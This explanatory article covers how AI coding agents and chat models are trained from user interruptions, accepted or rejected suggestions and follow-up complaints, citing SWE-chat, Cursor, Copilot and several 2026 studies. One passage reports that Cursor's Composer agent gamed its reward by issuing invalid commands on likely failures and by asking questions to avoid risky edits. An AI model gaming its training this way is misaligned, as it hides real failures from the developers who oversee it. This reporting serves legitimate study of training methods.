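| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | The person may still want the result |
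| They had received enough help to go on alone | 7% | It was good enough |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% | Very little |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | It may have been right for the old request |

In at least 19% of interruptions, then, users had reasons for stopping the assistant other than a problem with the work already done. A user who has enough help wants the assistant to stop, but she may be pleased with everything it has done so far. In these cases, a training method that penalises the whole turn would wrongly penalise the earlier work.

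In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Baumann and colleagues note that the rate of questions in their data is much lower than in Anthropic's. The developers they studied are early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may also count questions differently, so neither rate is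 necessarily typical of all users.

The timing of an interruption can help show why the user stopped the agent. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and move on to carrying it out, a step that makes up 0.1% of all its actions. These users had probably just seen the plan, so their stops are better evidence against it than a stop midway through a long run of commands.

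The 45.7% figure is harder to interpret because the language model that labelled the messages was instructed to count both "you changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead" as corrections. A user who sends the first is pointing out the agent's mistake, but one who sends the second may just have changed their mind. The labels are also rough, since the model agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time on 100 test messages.

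What developers do with the code is also evidence. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, a saved change to the project. Developers deleted about 30% before committing, and the agent itself replaced most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Code survival was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. The code may have been better, or developers may have checked it less carefully, just as a robot's supervisor may stay silent because she approves or because she isn't looking.

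### Requests that change midway

Baumann and colleagues also classified how people behaved over a whole session. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and correct how the agent pursues it, while "mind changers" revise the goal itself. One mind changer asked the agent to hide a command in a program, then decided to remove it. Users were mind changers in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything and in 8.0% of the others.

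These shares are approximate, because the labelling model agreed with human annotators on only 69 of 100 sessions. The label also doesn't show why the goal changed. The user with the hidden command may have come to dislike it, or may have had the same preferences as before but learned from the agent's work that nothing depended on it.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can follow such changes. They took 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route, and had a language model split each into an opening request and a later message. The message added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. It arrived 60% of the way through the agent's usual course of action, and the agent had to continue from there.

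When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest of the six models completed about 23%. In one failed attempt, the user gave a different starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent failed to change it in the route form, so it reported times for the old route. An agent has to find and redo whatever depended on the old request, which is harder than acknowledging the new one.

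Opus 4.5 succeeded on 42% of tasks after three interruptions in a row, compared with 21% after only one. Each interruption supplied information that the task required, so an agent that had received only one was still missing the rest, and the difference isn't evidence that interruptions themselves help.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even with better models, the benchmark would measure only whether an agent follows the latest instruction, not whether it can tell a new preference from a corrected mistake. The simulated user's real goal never changed, because the researchers wrote the messages so that the full set always added up to the original task.

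### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

The simplest reaction to learn from is whether someone accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains a model that predicts a developer's next edit. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer accepts with probability p, then:

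expected reward from showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This method needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer edits something else or hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. If she is still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds, the training data therefore record a rejection. Under a drift-diffusion model, the same delay would suggest that she found the choice close.

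People also sometimes delete suggestions they have accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters developers accept and keep, so text they later delete no longer counts as a success.

Finished work cannot replace this kind of evidence. When GitHub trained a model to predict a developer's next edit, it first used pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests contain a developer's final changes, but not the false starts and half-written lines that came before them.

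Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they turn users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The agent also learned to avoid penalties by exploiting flaws in its training. The developers had been discarding any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

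### Training on follow-up messages

A complaint contains more information than a rejection because it can describe what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message to assess each token of the previous answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. They give the model the conversation again, this time with the user's follow-up included, and compare how probable each token is with and without it:

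score of a token = log P(token | conversation, follow-up) − log P(token | conversation)

Both probabilities also depend on the preceding tokens. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The researchers call this *self-distillation*, because the model learns from its own behaviour in hindsight.

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. If the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 90% and lowers the probability of continuing after it from 50% to 5%, "yes" scores 0.4 and the token that continues the answer scores −2.3, so the model learns to keep the answer and drop the rest.

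The method depends on how the researchers present the follow-up message to the model. If a user complains that an answer was too long, the answer was probably long, so a model that simply predicted the missing answer might assign a higher probability to extra words. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by instructing the model to use the follow-up message as guidance.

They trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, first with conversations selected because they contained feedback and then with a random sample of the same size.

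| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the training needed no ratings and no separate reward model. The method also mostly ignores changes of subject. If someone asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the scores for the email are close to zero.

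In another test, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then wanted detailed, professional ones. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful if a user's taste has changed, but if she wanted professional answers only for one afternoon's work, the model could overwrite a preference she still has.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with a different method. They asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained weaker models to imitate the rewrites. When the rewrites took account of the complaints, one weaker model, Vicuna-7B, improved from 6.09 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a benchmark of longer, more complex ones. When it was trained on rewritten answers to randomly chosen prompts, without complaints as a guide,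 it scored 28.7 on the second benchmark.

One possible explanation is that the longer questions already specify what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Liu and colleagues also found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. Rewarding every answer that earned praise would therefore make the model less safe.

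Part of the problem is that a complaint may apply to one answer or to every answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each message into separate points and have the model sort them into three groups:

- A *Fix* is something that every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a corrected fact.
- A *Spec* is a refinement that only some valid answers would include, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
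- A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour. A second component learns from Specs when to add a refinement to a particular answer and when to leave the answer alone. Nulls have no effect. This addresses the same problem as interpreting a push on a robot arm, which may express a lasting preference or only correct one path.

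When Qwen3-8B sorted the feedback from real conversations, it classed 19% of the points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. Only the Fixes justified changing how the model behaves for everyone. Keeping Fixes and Specs apart also improved another model's score on open-ended answers, from 64.6 when both changed the default behavior to 66.4 with the full method.

Li and colleagues also found that simulated users give much better feedback than real ones. The first feedback on a task was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on in 97% of simulated cases, but in only 50% of real ones. The two datasets covered different tasks, but most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A developer who tests a training method only on simulated users will probably overestimate how much the method can learn from real complaints.

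### People who leave without a follow-up

None of these methods can learn from a user who doesn't reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations but could not use around 6,000 of them, because the user left after one question and one answer.

Leaving out conversations where the user doesn't write back can make users seem either less or more satisfied than they are. Suppose 70% of answers satisfy the user, and 40% of satisfied users send another message. If 70% of dissatisfied users also write back, satisfied users make up only 57% of those who do. If just 20% of dissatisfied users write back because most give up, the share is 82%, even though the assistant is equally good in both cases.

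Training could make this worse. If one kind of bad answer makes people complain and another makes them leave, a method that learns only from follow-ups penalises only the first kind. The model could then drift towards answers that make people leave without complaining. Composer's invalid commands show that a model can learn to exploit what its training fails to penalise.

SWE-chat has a similar gap. Its logs are attached to commits, so a session never enters the dataset if the developer throws away everything the agent produced. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this average would fall to 65.9 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and all scored zero, to 58.6 if they made up 20%, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

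Zero is the most pessimistic assumption. A more general version is:

average success = 73.2 × (1 − a) + s × a

Here a is the share of sessions that are missing and s is their average score. If a is 30%, the true average could be between 51.2, if every missing session failed completely, and 81.2, if every one succeeded. Some may well have succeeded, since a developer can understand the problem from the agent's explanation and write the code herself. The people who told Claude Code to stop because they had enough help were in much the same position.

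The ratings of the recorded sessions also rely on an assumption about endings. The rating model was instructed to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign and to give the ending heavy weight. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. A developer could not use these ratings to find out whether users who stop abruptly have succeeded or given up, because the rating model had already been told how to interpret such endings.

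Developers could learn more by asking a random sample of people who leave why they left, as Baymard did with online shoppers, or by checking whether users soon return with the same problem. But the most frustrated users may not answer, and they may take their problem to a competitor instead of returning.

### Evidence that people did not mean to give

To fill these gaps, the makers of AI assistants would have to record more of what people choose not to send or keep. Someone who deletes a sentence before sending it has decided not to share it, even though the deletion might reveal what they were unsure about.

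Some assistants already process text as the user types it. Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, so it can receive a line that the user deletes a moment later. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues say they train the model on which suggestions users accept and reject, but they don't say whether Cursor keeps the deleted text.

In April 2026, GitHub began training its models on Copilot interactions from individual accounts, though not business ones, unless users opt out. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) quotes the company's list of what it collects, which includes suggestions that users accept or modify. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company does not train on the stored contents of private projects, but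 that the prompts and code snippets it does use may come from someone working in one. A developer could therefore contribute an early draft of a project she keeps private.

The developers in SWE-chat, by contrast, opted in to recording and published their own logs, and the researchers removed names, passwords and other sensitive details before releasing the data. The dataset includes only sessions that led to a commit, partly because it relies on what developers agree to share. To reduce that bias without collecting discarded work, an assistant's maker could record only that a session ended and ask volunteers why.
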